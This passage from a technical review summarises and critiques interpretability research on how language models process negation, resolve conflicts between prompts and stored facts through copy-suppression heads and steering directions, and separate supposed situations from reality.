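Zhou and colleagues then applied the logit lens to what attention in layers 10 to 18 added at the last token. The promoted tokens included "solid" when the prompt contained "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". To count such cases, they had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, check the ten most promoted tokens in each layer for any related to the negated concept. It found at least one in more than 80% of examples. Among the most demoted tokens, it found words related to the phrase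 after "not" in more than 30% of examples, such as "Europeans" for "Europe". Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

The contrast between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. An example counts if even one of its 90 tokens, ten from each of nine layers, is related. Far more words also fit "not an amphibian" than "amphibian", so chance matches are more likely. Under the annotator's instructions, even "Remaining" counted as a sign of "not biodegradable". Most importantly, Zhou and colleagues give no corresponding count for plain prompts. A relation head that promotes many kinds of animal in response to "animal" would promote some that are not amphibians, whether or not the prompt contains "not", and the annotator could count these as evidence of construction.

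Zhou and colleagues also studied how MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 of Llama turn this information into an answer. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, that people can often interpret. On a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one latent promoted "Windows" and ".exe", a clear example of a component that promotes the right alternatives. They inspected about 50 latents for each of about 20 prompts, but found interpretable latents of this kind for only eight prompts.

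### Negated questions in newer models

Yoon and colleagues studied questions closer to ordinary factual recall, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They built 105,048 pairs of plain and negated prompts from six existing datasets, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". Two of the datasets, PopQA and RippleEdits, ask about real-world facts. For each model, they took the plain questions it had answered correctly and measured how often its answer changed under negation:

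| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | Average of all datasets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 40.8% | 14.1% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 58.1% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3-27B-IT | 68.2% | 44.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.4% | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.3% | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 56.2% | 32.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 55.3% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (closed) | 66.3% | 51.0% | 60.3% |

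Even the closed commercial models repeated the original answer in roughly 40% to 50% of cases. Some of these repetitions may have occurred because people seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model could treat "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear, but deliberately did not require them to sound natural.

When an answer did change, the new one was still in the right category 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. Suppression alone would not explain this, since it could make "France" the model's answer in the example above.

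When a question was negated, models repeated their original answer more often if they were more confident in it. They also gave certain answers to negated questions especially often. For example, a model might usually name Paris when asked for a city that is not a given country's capital, which is correct for Spain but wrong for France. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset that Yoon and colleagues could compare, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also the one they tended to give to negated questions.

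### The route from "not" to the answer

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of negation mainly in Gemma 3-12B-IT, using pairs in which the model had given a suitable alternative. They measured how far an intervention moves the model's preference back to where it stood on the plain prompt. Let g be the log-probability of the alternative minus that of the original answer. The measure is

shift = (g on negated prompt − g after intervention) / (g on negated prompt − g on plain prompt)

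If g is 2 on the negated prompt, −5 on the plain one and 0.6 after the intervention, the shift is 1.4/7, or 20%.

The intervention replaced what attention carried along one route with its value from the paired prompt. Doing this on the direct route from "not" to the last token had almost no effect, with a shift of at most 1.3%. The shift was 15.1% in layers 8 to 11 for the route from "not" to the words that specify the category, such as "the capital of". The routes to the last token from those words and from the remaining words of the prompt each had a shift of 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. Most of the effect of "not" therefore reaches the last token through other words.

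The negation signal can't always pass through the category words. The dataset also contains completions such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", where "the occupation of" comes before "not". Attention can't carry the negation back to those earlier words, so the signal must take another route. The averages over six datasets don't show the difference between these completions and those where the category words follow "not".

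The route from the subject, "Spain", to the last token mattered later, in layers 28 to 31, with a shift of 15.6%. Separate interventions showed that this effect came mainly from how strongly heads attended to "Spain", and much less from the information at that position. Because "not" comes before "Spain" in this question, it could have changed the subject's vector, which was impossible in the Eiffel Tower prompt. Such changes had little effect, which suggests that the model enriches the subject in much the same way with and without negation.

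### A common negation direction

Negation changes the residual stream at the last token in a similar way whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the vector for each plain prompt from the vector for its negated version, then averaged the differences to get a negation direction, d. At layer 22 of Gemma 3-12B-IT, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 with d, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

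They then subtracted d from the vector for the negated prompt:

h′ = h − βd

where β sets the strength of the intervention. This restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. It also pushed the outputs of later attention and MLP layers back towards their values on the plain prompt. Because the direction is so similar across questions, it can hardly specify the alternative answer for each one. It seems to act as a general signal of negation that later components turn into a different answer.

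Part of the common change may come from the extra word in the prompt, since Yoon and colleagues added "not" without adding a word such as "indeed" to the plain version. The extra word alone is unlikely to explain why removing the direction restores the original answer, but comparing the negated prompts with plain prompts that include "indeed" would show how much of d is specific to negation.

The effect also differed between models. These results come from subtracting d once, at one preselected layer per model:

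| Model | Original answer without removal | Original answer after removal | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B-IT | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |

The failure in Llama depends on the layer. The test used layer 24, but when Yoon and colleagues tried all layers, the effect peaked at layer 13. In a separate test on factual questions, removing the direction at layer 14 produced a shift of 21%. The shift was only 5% in Qwen3.5-9B, so the direction seems to matter much less in that model.

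### Heads and neurons that change the answer

Yoon and colleagues next looked for the components that respond to this signal. They ranked attention heads by how much their attention changed under negation, and MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the preference for the alternative. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, returning the top five heads to their plain-prompt values reversed 21.4% of the change caused by negation. Returning the top 256 neurons reversed 24.7%, and returning both reversed 35.2%. Random sets of the same size reversed about 2% at most, so the selected components matter, but almost two thirds of the change remains unexplained.

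Under negation, the heads that support "Madrid" by reading from "Spain" attend less to the subject, so their support weakens. One of these heads, head 13 in layer 31 (L31H13), contributes little on its own, since restoring only what it reads from the subject produced a shift of 0.8%.

The heads that support the whole category attend more to the category words under negation. This could explain why the alternatives are usually cities when the answer should be a city. But these heads may also favor the alternative over the original answer. When Yoon and colleagues removed one of them, L25H8, the alternative became about 40% less probable on average, while the original answer became about four times as probable.

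The researchers describe the neurons as promoting particular alternatives, usually the same few within a category, whatever the original answer was. But at least when amplified, these neurons mostly suppress answers. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to negation, the probability of the alternative fell to about a third of its previous value, while the original answer became nearly 4,000 times less probable. The alternative therefore became more probable only relative to the original answer.

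To see how negation changes the representation as a whole, Yoon and colleagues trained two DAS subspaces on plain prompts, one that controls the category of the answer and one that controls which answer within a category the model prefers. Negation largely preserved the representation in the category subspace but changed it in the preference subspace. The change was in a similar direction for different questions in the same category, and it favoured the answer the model gives most often under negation. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison of vectors doesn't prove that the category subspace still has the same effect on the answer to a negated prompt.

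They contrast this with accounts of how people understand negation, in which a person first represents the positive statement and then uses it to decide what to exclude. In Gemma, the shift in preference depends too little on which answer must be excluded. The model weakens the original answer and strengthens the answers it tends to favour, and it fails when the original answer is one of them.

### Successes and failures compared

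The mechanism still operates when a model repeats its answer, because L31H13 attends less to the subject on the negated prompt than on the plain one. In these failures, its attention to the subject fell from 38.1% to 17.2%, compared with a larger fall from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases. Yoon and colleagues found the same contrast within 150 questions that the model got right with one form of negation and wrong with another, so the difference isn't just between easy and hard facts.

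However, the remaining attention to the subject is not the main cause of the failures. Yoon and colleagues took 606 prompts on which the model repeated its answer and removed everything that five such heads read from the subject. The model still repeated the answer on 94.9% of the prompts. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons instead reduced this to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

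They also tested whether these heads support the original answer more strongly in the cases that later fail, which could explain why confident answers are harder to overturn. They found no sign of this in any of the four models. Strong recall may still override negation, but through other components.

Based on these findings, Yoon and colleagues developed a training method that amplifies a model's own response to negation, with a larger correction when the original answer is more confident. They trained Gemma 3-12B-IT only on PopQA. The rate at which it changed its answer when a question was negated rose from 58% to 97% on PopQA and from 47% to 85% on the other five datasets, with almost no effect on plain questions. Four of those five datasets supply the relevant information in documents or images, so the improvement extended beyond stored facts. This suggests that the model's response to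 negation is at least partly independent of where the answer comes from.

A crude solution can also produce a high rate of changed answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers reached the same 97% rate on PopQA, but the model then gave a single answer about 92% of the time within each category.

### Do the findings hold for each dataset?

Answer-change rates are available for each dataset, but most of the causal results are not. Yoon and colleagues averaged the effects of the negation direction, heads and neurons over the six datasets with equal weight, so a direction with no effect in one dataset could still have a large average effect.

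They ran a separate test on the two factual datasets together. Removing the negation direction from Gemma 3-12B-IT brought back the original answer in 56.6% of 612 pairs. Then, with the direction still removed, they set the selected heads and neurons to the values they normally have on the negated prompt. The original answer then appeared in 17.4% of cases, 39 percentage points fewer than when they restored random components. For stored facts, then, much of the direction's effect passes through these components. Restoring the selected components also reduced the return of the original answer in the other three models, by 7 to 12 points more than restoring random components did.

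The important neurons vary more between questions than the overall ranking shows. Yoon and colleagues also selected the top 256 neurons for each of 72 combinations of dataset and relation. On average, 21.5% of these were among the overall top 256, whereas random selection from the 353,280 candidates would give an overlap below 0.1%. Some neurons are therefore important across relations, but most of the important neurons for a given relation are outside the overall top 256.

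Two of the six datasets, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, are labelled "logical reasoning". Their questions include "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?", which the model answers from documents about invented people. A model may have to combine several statements to find the father-in-law, but the questions don't test whether it can recognise a valid argument from its form. They provide little evidence on whether negation in factual prompts uses the same mechanism as negation in formal inference.

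### Evidence from two other studies

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, also places negation inside the factual recall pathway. It argues against a separate switch that flips the answer at the last token. Information about the negation first combines with information about the relation, then moves to the last token in the middle and later layers. One of its main effects there is to reduce attention to the subject. This account closely matches that of Yoon and colleagues, but the two studies used overlapping model families, so the newer one adds less evidence about other kinds of models.

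Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, instead describe a compact negation circuit in GPT-2 Small, made up of a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. They compare the probability of the same target word after plain and negated text:

score = log P(target after plain text) − log P(target after negated text)

They count a positive score as a failure and report failures on 100% of their sentences about capitals. This seems backwards if the target is the original answer. "France" is correct after "Paris is the capital of" and wrong after "Paris is not the capital of", so a model that responds properly to "not" should have a positive score. On that reading, the average score of 2.04 means that "not" cut the probability of the original answer to about an eighth of its value without "not", and GPT-2 Small would be sensitive to negation, like the larger models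 that Zhou and colleagues tested.

The experiments show that these heads can influence the predictions, but not that they compute negation. Disabling them raised the score on Al Mofael and colleagues' own sentences about abilities but lowered it slightly, from 0.762 to 0.755, on the outside dataset xNot360. The researchers suggest that the heads may carry a general bias toward affirmative statements in the first set and respond to words such as "not" in the second. GPT-2 Small may also be too weak to reveal a logical operation, since it scored near chance on synthetic tests of formal negation in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*.

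### Why do the studies disagree about construction?

Zhou and colleagues see construction as the main mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues describe weaker retrieval combined with a bias towards answers the model tends to give. The form of the prompt could partly explain this difference.

"An animal that is not an amphibian" names the category to exclude and leaves familiar categories such as mammals and birds. Likewise, "not gas" leaves little besides "solid" and "liquid". A model can build a useful representation of these phrases without recalling a fact about any particular thing. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes a single city, which the prompt doesn't name, and leaves every other city in the world. No familiar concept covers that set, so a representation of it would promote little more than cities in general. Construction should therefore work well for the prompts about animals, while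 suppression combined with support for the category should work better for the question about Spain. The findings broadly fit this prediction.

The two groups also looked for suppression in different words. Zhou and colleagues counted demoted words related to the phrase after "not", such as "Europeans", while Yoon and colleagues measured the score of the original answer, such as "Madrid". A model could strongly suppress "frog" without demoting words that an annotator would link to "amphibian".

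The two studies also measure promotion differently. Zhou and colleagues counted the words that attention promoted on the negated prompt, while Yoon and colleagues mostly compared negated prompts with plain ones. So a head that promotes many animals on both kinds of prompt could count as construction by Zhou's method and as support for the category by Yoon's.

The layers involved suggest that the mechanisms are not entirely different. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found the critical attention around layer 14. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, removing the negation direction had its largest effect at layer 13. The signal seems to reach the last token at a similar depth for both kinds of prompt, so any difference probably lies in what later layers do with it.

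Neither group tested both prompt forms with one method, so the influence of prompt form remains a hypothesis. A direct test would put the same fact into both forms, as in "A capital city that is not in Spain is" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and run them through the same model. It should also vary which answers remain possible after "not" while keeping the grammar fixed. "A number that is not even" leaves a familiar category, the odd numbers, whereas "a number that is not seven" does not. If this difference is what matters, attention should promote alternatives more strongly for "not even" than for "not seven", when each is compared with the same prompt using "indeed" in place of "not".

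### What negation shares with recall

Negation and recall share some components, since heads that help to extract the original answer on plain prompts attend less to the subject on negated ones. How much recall depends on these heads is less certain. When Yoon and colleagues removed what the five selected heads read from the subject on plain prompts, the original answer became only about 8% less probable in Gemma 3-12B-IT, in the cases where negation later succeeded. In Gemma 3-4B-IT, it became about 70% less probable. Other heads may do most of the extraction in the larger model, or make up for the loss. Yoon and colleagues tested the 256 neurons only on negated prompts, so whether plain recall needs them is also unknown.

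The evidence for shared representations is stronger. The information at the subject seems to stay much the same under negation, and the subspace that holds the answer's category on plain prompts changes little. Negation adds a separate direction to these representations. In the Gemma models, this direction changes how later components use the representations.

When a prompt contains a negation, the model enriches the subject and begins to extract an attribute as it does in plain recall, but it also has to carry "not" through the prompt and combine it with the relation. For factual questions like the one about Spain, the best-supported view is that negation modifies recall in progress. The case for a separate operation is stronger for prompts such as "not gas", where a model may be able to represent the alternatives without first recalling the answer it has to avoid.

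## What happens when the prompt contradicts a stored fact?

A false statement about a fact supplies a replacement answer, whereas the word "not" only rules out the original one. After "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in", a model can recall "Paris" from its weights or copy "Rome" from the previous sentence. Most research on this conflict uses prompts like this and looks for the components that favour each answer.

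### The task and its measure

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". In Pythia-1.4b they found one attention head that promoted the stored capital and another that promoted the capital in the prompt. Reversing and slightly weakening the first head's output made the model give the false city 88% of the time and the true one 4%. Making the model give the true city more often was harder. The first head also promoted geographical words in general, so it may matter little for other kinds of fact.

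Later work mostly follows a version by Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*. Their prompts state a false attribute and then repeat the sentence up to the answer, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They took 10,000 of these from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues that pairs each true answer with a false one, and tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. Their measure is a logit difference:

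Δcofa = logit of the false answer − logit of the true answer

A positive value means that the model scores "Google" above "Apple". Direct logit attribution measures the same difference for a single layer or head. Over the whole network, GPT-2 scored the false answer above the true one in 96% of prompts, and Pythia did so in about 70%.

### Where each answer appears

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every position. In GPT-2's early layers, the true answer scored highest at the subject, "iPhone", and the false answer scored highest at its own position in the first sentence. At the last position, both scores rose across the layers to about 15. The false answer scored higher after the fifth layer, and attention contributed more to its lead than the MLPs did.

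The model seems to recall the fact from the subject as usual while also copying from the first sentence, but the evidence for recall is weak. "Developed by" raises the scores of many companies, so the score of "Apple" could rise even if the model were not recalling who developed the iPhone. Comparing it with the score of a third company, such as "Sony", would help show whether the model is recalling the developer or just raising the scores of companies in general.

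The high score at the subject has a simpler explanation too. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that the subject contains the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. For example, the product name "Honda Aviator" includes its maker. In these prompts the model can copy either the true answer or the false one, so a true answer doesn't show that it recalled the fact.

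*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the pattern at the subject for prompts about vehicles, but not for those about arts and entertainment, which seldom contain the answer. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the true answer scored highest at the end of the relation in the first sentence (the first "developed by"). At that point the model has not yet reached "Google", so it is completing an ordinary factual prompt.

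### Heads that favour the fact by suppressing the copy

A few attention heads in GPT-2 have most of the influence on which answer the model gives. Four of them, L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10, strongly promote the false answer. Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, account for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against it. When Ortu and colleagues ablated both, the share of true answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

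Attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 help the true answer, "Apple", outscore the false one, "Google", by lowering the score of "Google" rather than by retrieving the fact. They attend mainly to "Google", not to "iPhone", and have little effect on the score of "Apple".

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already described this behaviour in L10H7. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which GPT-2 might complete with "love" because that word has just appeared. The process has three steps:

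1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text.
2. The head detects this prediction and attends to the earlier occurrence of the token.
3. The head lowers the token's score, which makes room for a better answer, such as "war".

McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to check the last two steps. In a simplified setting, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attended most strongly to the token the model was predicting. For 84.7%, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

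They then tested how much of the head's effect on ordinary web text this process explains. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with ablating its direct effect entirely:

effect explained = 1 − (change in output when only copy suppression remains / change in output when nothing remains)

The change in output here is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities move from their normal values. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of this change, so it is this head's main function on all kinds of text and not a special response to false statements.

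Like backup heads, copy suppression can make an ablated head look less important than it is. Suppose one head adds 6 to the score of "Google" and a later head, in response, subtracts 3. Ablating the first head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect on sentences that introduce John and Mary, describe Mary giving something away, and stop just before the recipient's name, "John". After they ablated the heads that copy "John", L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

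### Putting the true answer in the prompt

Ortu and colleagues also strengthened two suppressing heads in GPT-2 and three in Pythia-6.9B by multiplying their attention from the last position to the false attribute by 5. The share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50% in GPT-2 and from 30% to about 50% in Pythia. They described this as strengthening factual recall.

Campregher and colleagues tested that description by replacing the false attribute with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make the model give the true answer less often if they suppress copying in general, but not if they only suppress answers that conflict with a stored fact.

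GPT-2's share of true answers fell below 90% with attention multiplied by 5, and below 70% with attention multiplied by 10. Pythia's share also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also". Strengthening random heads in the same layers of GPT-2 by up to 10 times changed little, which suggests that a large multiplier doesn't damage the output regardless of which heads it is applied to. However, Campregher and colleagues ran that control on the original prompts, so it doesn't completely rule out general damage on the new ones.

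Invented scores show how a single operation can produce both results. Strengthening the heads here subtracts 8 from whichever company the first sentence names:

| First sentence names | Heads | Apple | Google | the | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Normal | 12 | 13 | 10 | Google |
| Google | Strengthened | 12 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| Apple | Normal | 17 | 8 | 10 | Apple |
| Apple | Strengthened | 9 | 8 | 10 | the |

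The heads also help much less when the subject doesn't contain the true answer. With attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of prompts whose subject contained it, but in only 23% of prompts whose subject didn't. In 45% of the latter, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one. The model needs another source for "Apple" even when the heads suppress "Google". Pythia-6.9B seems to recall more, since its share of true answers when the subject didn't contain them rose from about 30% to about 40%.

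### Repetition, wording and subject matter

If the false answer wins because the model is copying, it should win most often when the second sentence repeats the form of the first. Campregher and colleagues combined three sentence forms in all possible ways. These are the shares of true answers they found in GPT-2 without strengthening any heads:

| Form of the first sentence | Second: plain | Second: "Consider X. It …" | Second: "Many people know X. It …" |
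|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.1% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| "Consider X. It …" | 21.9% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| "Many people know X. It …" | 19.3% | 7.6% | 0.1% |

In every column, the true answer appears least often when the two forms match. Because the premise contradicts the fact equally in all nine cells, much of the false answer's advantage depends on the repeated form.

Dotsinski and colleagues turned the second sentence into a question: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the repeated sentence. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

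Strengthening the two suppressing heads raised the number of true answers to these 4,329 questions from 2,158 to 2,751 (64%) and cut the number of false answers from 2,171 to 175. Most of the lost false answers were replaced by other words rather than true answers, as one would expect if the heads block copying without supplying the fact. The share of true answers reaches 94% only if one leaves out the prompts on which the model gave neither answer.

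The word at the start of the prompt matters much less than the sentence form. GPT-2 gave the true answer in 5.0% of prompts that began with "Redefine", 6.3% with "Validate", 3.4% with "Fact Check" and 1.9% with "Review". If GPT-2 treated "Redefine" as an instruction to accept a new fact, it should respond quite differently to "Fact Check". Campregher and colleagues also tried "Pretend the following is true", and the main heads in GPT-2 still supported the same answers as before.

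The results also depend on subject matter. Two categories, vehicles and computers, make up more than half of the GPT-2 dataset, and their product names often contain the maker's name. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened L10H7 and L11H10, true answers became the majority in those two categories and in internet and telecoms, but in no others. They also found that GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 plain prompts, although the dataset was supposed to contain only facts the model knew. They excluded the other prompts from their own experiments.

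Some heads in Pythia-6.9B support either the true or the false answer depending on the type of answer. For example, Campregher and colleagues found that L24H5 supports the false answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Its average Δcofa over the whole dataset is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

### Are there special heads in newer models?

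In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head, L27H20, that strongly promotes the false answer. Support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Disabling L27H20, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to about 22%. Size alone can't explain the contrast with Pythia-6.9B, which is nearly as large. Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or the logit lens may fail to find the important ones. The second possibility is realistic because, in the lens analysis, about half of each answer's final score came from the last layer, a result the researchers could not explain.

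Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, show that a head's role can also depend on how the prompt presents the false claim. They compared a single false sentence with a fluent paragraph supporting the same claim, mainly in a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters. Removing head L9H3 raised the probability of the false answer by 13 percentage points after the single sentence but lowered it by 17 points after the paragraph. For two of the four heads whose removal most favoured the false answer after a single sentence, removal had the opposite effect after a paragraph.

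Combining interventions did not help much either. After a supporting paragraph, the true answer had a probability of 3%. Ablating the best single head raised it to 12% and ablating the best three raised it to 24%, but ablating the best ten raised it only to 14%. Li and colleagues suggest that each ablation changes the input to later heads and therefore what those heads do. If so, labels such as "memory head" and "context head" may describe a head's effect on one kind of prompt rather than a fixed function.

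### A direction that selects the source

A model could also have a more general mechanism that determines whether it answers from its weights or from the prompt. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for one by adding an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow this instruction, then patched attention outputs at the last position between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. The answer seemed to arrive in later layers, which partly differed between the stored answer and the one in the prompt, although both needed layer 24.

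They then learned a single direction u in the residual stream after layer 16, using a method based on DAS. Instead of giving the model an instruction, they set the position along that direction by hand:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

Setting c = 6 should make the model answer from the prompt, and setting c = −6 should make it answer from its weights. An item counted as correct only if both settings gave the right answer. The fine-tuned model got 83% of items right this way, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of items in the original Instruct model, which had not been trained on the task. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B.

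The direction is better evidence of a general mechanism than a list of attention heads because it also worked in a model it wasn't trained on. But Minder and colleagues' prompts included an instruction about which source to use, while the "Redefine" prompts leave the two answers to compete, so their results don't show that the same direction determines the answer to a "Redefine" prompt.

### How stable is the preference?

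*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the most extensive recent comparison, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters on capitals and five other relations. Larger models gave the stored answer more often overall, partly because small models don't know some of the facts. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so when they repeated a false author from the prompt, they were not overriding a stored fact.

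The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models gave the stored answer. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the stored answer in 0% of cases when the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", or the equivalent for another country, and in 95% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 2% and 95%. Researchers who each tested only one of these wordings would reach opposite conclusions about whether these models follow the prompt.

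Repeating the false capital again favoured it, with two statements raising its share to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. A fluent passage supporting the false claim also made the false answer more common in all 31 models. In Pythia-2.8b, placing 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29% to 93%. Placing the same prose before the false statement raised it to only 41%. Simple copying of recent text doesn't explain this difference, since the false statement is closer to the question in the second arrangement. The effect was reversed in two models from other families, where prose between the statement and the question reduced false answers by 28 percentage points (Qwen3-4B) and 39 points (the base version of Ministral-3 3B).

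Fouilhé and colleagues also negated the false statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". A model that copied capital cities regardless of meaning would answer "London" as often as it did without the negation. Pythia-160M came close to this, but in Pythia-12B the negation reduced the share of answers that repeated the city in the prompt by 42 percentage points. At least in the larger model, copying depends partly on what the sentence asserts.

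### Copying, recall and counterfactual reasoning

Copying and recall seem to share some of the components that bring an answer to the last position. L10H0 is one of the GPT-2 heads that promote the false answer, and it also has a role in plain recall. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes it as carrying the country's name to the last position when GPT-2 names a capital. L10H0 resembles the imaginary head H described earlier, which moves information for both tasks, whether it comes from the weights or the text. Layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B may also move information from both sources, but patching a whole attention layer can't show whether the same heads handle both.

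The two answers differ more clearly in their sources. The model copies the false answer from the prompt but has to get the true one from its weights, at least when the subject doesn't contain it. Heads L10H7 and L11H10 regulate copying and supply neither answer. Ablating them makes the model give the true answer less often, without removing any stored fact.

The model doesn't need to reason about a situation in which Google developed the iPhone, because the expected answer is already in the prompt and repeating the sentence makes it easy to find. The effect of sentence form, the small effect of "Redefine" and the test with the true answer all indicate that the standard task measures copying against recall. Many of the GPT-2 prompts don't even separate the two, because the model can copy the true answer as well.

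A test of counterfactual reasoning needs an answer that follows from the premise but that neither copying nor recall would give. For example, a prompt could say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and ask which country it is in. The correct answer would be "Italy", but a model that copied would say "Rome" and one that ignored the premise would say "France". Minder and colleagues included some questions that require an inference, but not all of them meet this standard. One says that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, then asks which country Tunis is in. The expected answer, "France", is the only country named in the prompt, so a model could get it right by copying.

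The arithmetic questions from Minder and colleagues are a stricter test. If the prompt states that 5 + 1 = 8, a model has to work out that (5 + 1)/2 is 4, which is neither in the prompt nor the usual answer. They report that models generally did better when the prompt included the final answer than when it changed only one step of the calculation. Setting the direction by hand still worked at least about as well on these questions as giving the written instruction. Copying and reasoning may therefore share a mechanism for relying on the prompt, even if working out what follows from the premise takes further steps.

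## How does a model keep a supposed situation apart from the real one?

Someone who hears "Suppose the Eiffel Tower were in Rome" can say that the tower would then be in Italy, while still knowing that it is in Paris. To do the same, a language model has to represent both locations, select the one relevant to the question, and work out what follows from it. However, a model can answer the "Redefine" prompts just by copying.

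### Earlier models mostly followed word cues

Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested five older models on texts such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with". They checked whether each model gave "cabbages" a higher probability than "fish". On their larger set of such texts, the smallest GPT-2 preferred the word that fits the supposition in 53.7% of cases, and GPT-3 did so in 71.3%. When the texts instead began with a fact, such as "Because cats are carnivores", the two models preferred that same word in 29.5% and 2.5% of cases.

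A model could do this just by associating "vegetarians" with "cabbages". To test this, the researchers kept the supposition but changed the second sentence to "In reality, families feed cats with", which makes "fish" the right answer. GPT-2's share fell only slightly, to 51.9%. Among three other models, the share fell by less than 10 points in two and rose in one. Only GPT-3's share fell substantially, to 28.0%, and on a smaller set of items from psychology experiments it fell only from 68.8% to 56.2%.

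Current models do much better on simple cases. GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini-2.5 made no mistakes when Steele and colleagues asked them for an object's colour in reality and in a painting, but their correct answers don't show how they keep the two apart.

### A value slot and a router

Steele and colleagues looked for an internal representation of the context in which a value holds. A typical text reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." and is followed by another mention of the cup. The two statements appear in random order, and there are four possible colours. Other versions replace the painting with a belief, a dream, a film, an earlier time, reported speech, a possibility or a hypothetical, as in "If things were different, the cup would be green".

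Formal theories of meaning treat these contexts separately because they allow different inferences. For example, what was true yesterday may imply that someone is mistaken today, but what is true in a painting does not. In *Mental Spaces*, the linguist Gilles Fauconnier instead treats them all as mental spaces, which are partial assemblies that people construct as they think and talk. Steele and colleagues asked whether language models also use one mechanism for all these contexts.

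The proposed mechanism has two parts. The value slot is a small subspace at the position of the colour word that holds the colour, whether real or painted. The router is a small subspace at the position where the model answers, and it selects which context the model takes the colour from. Both names describe the effect of swapping a subspace, not a separate piece of the network.

The clearest evidence for this division comes from a companion paper about belief, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). It covers Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." followed by either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

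To test the slot, the researchers trained a DAS subspace to control one of the two answers and then applied it to the other. Its effect on the second answer was 87% to 95% as large as on the first, so this subspace apparently holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

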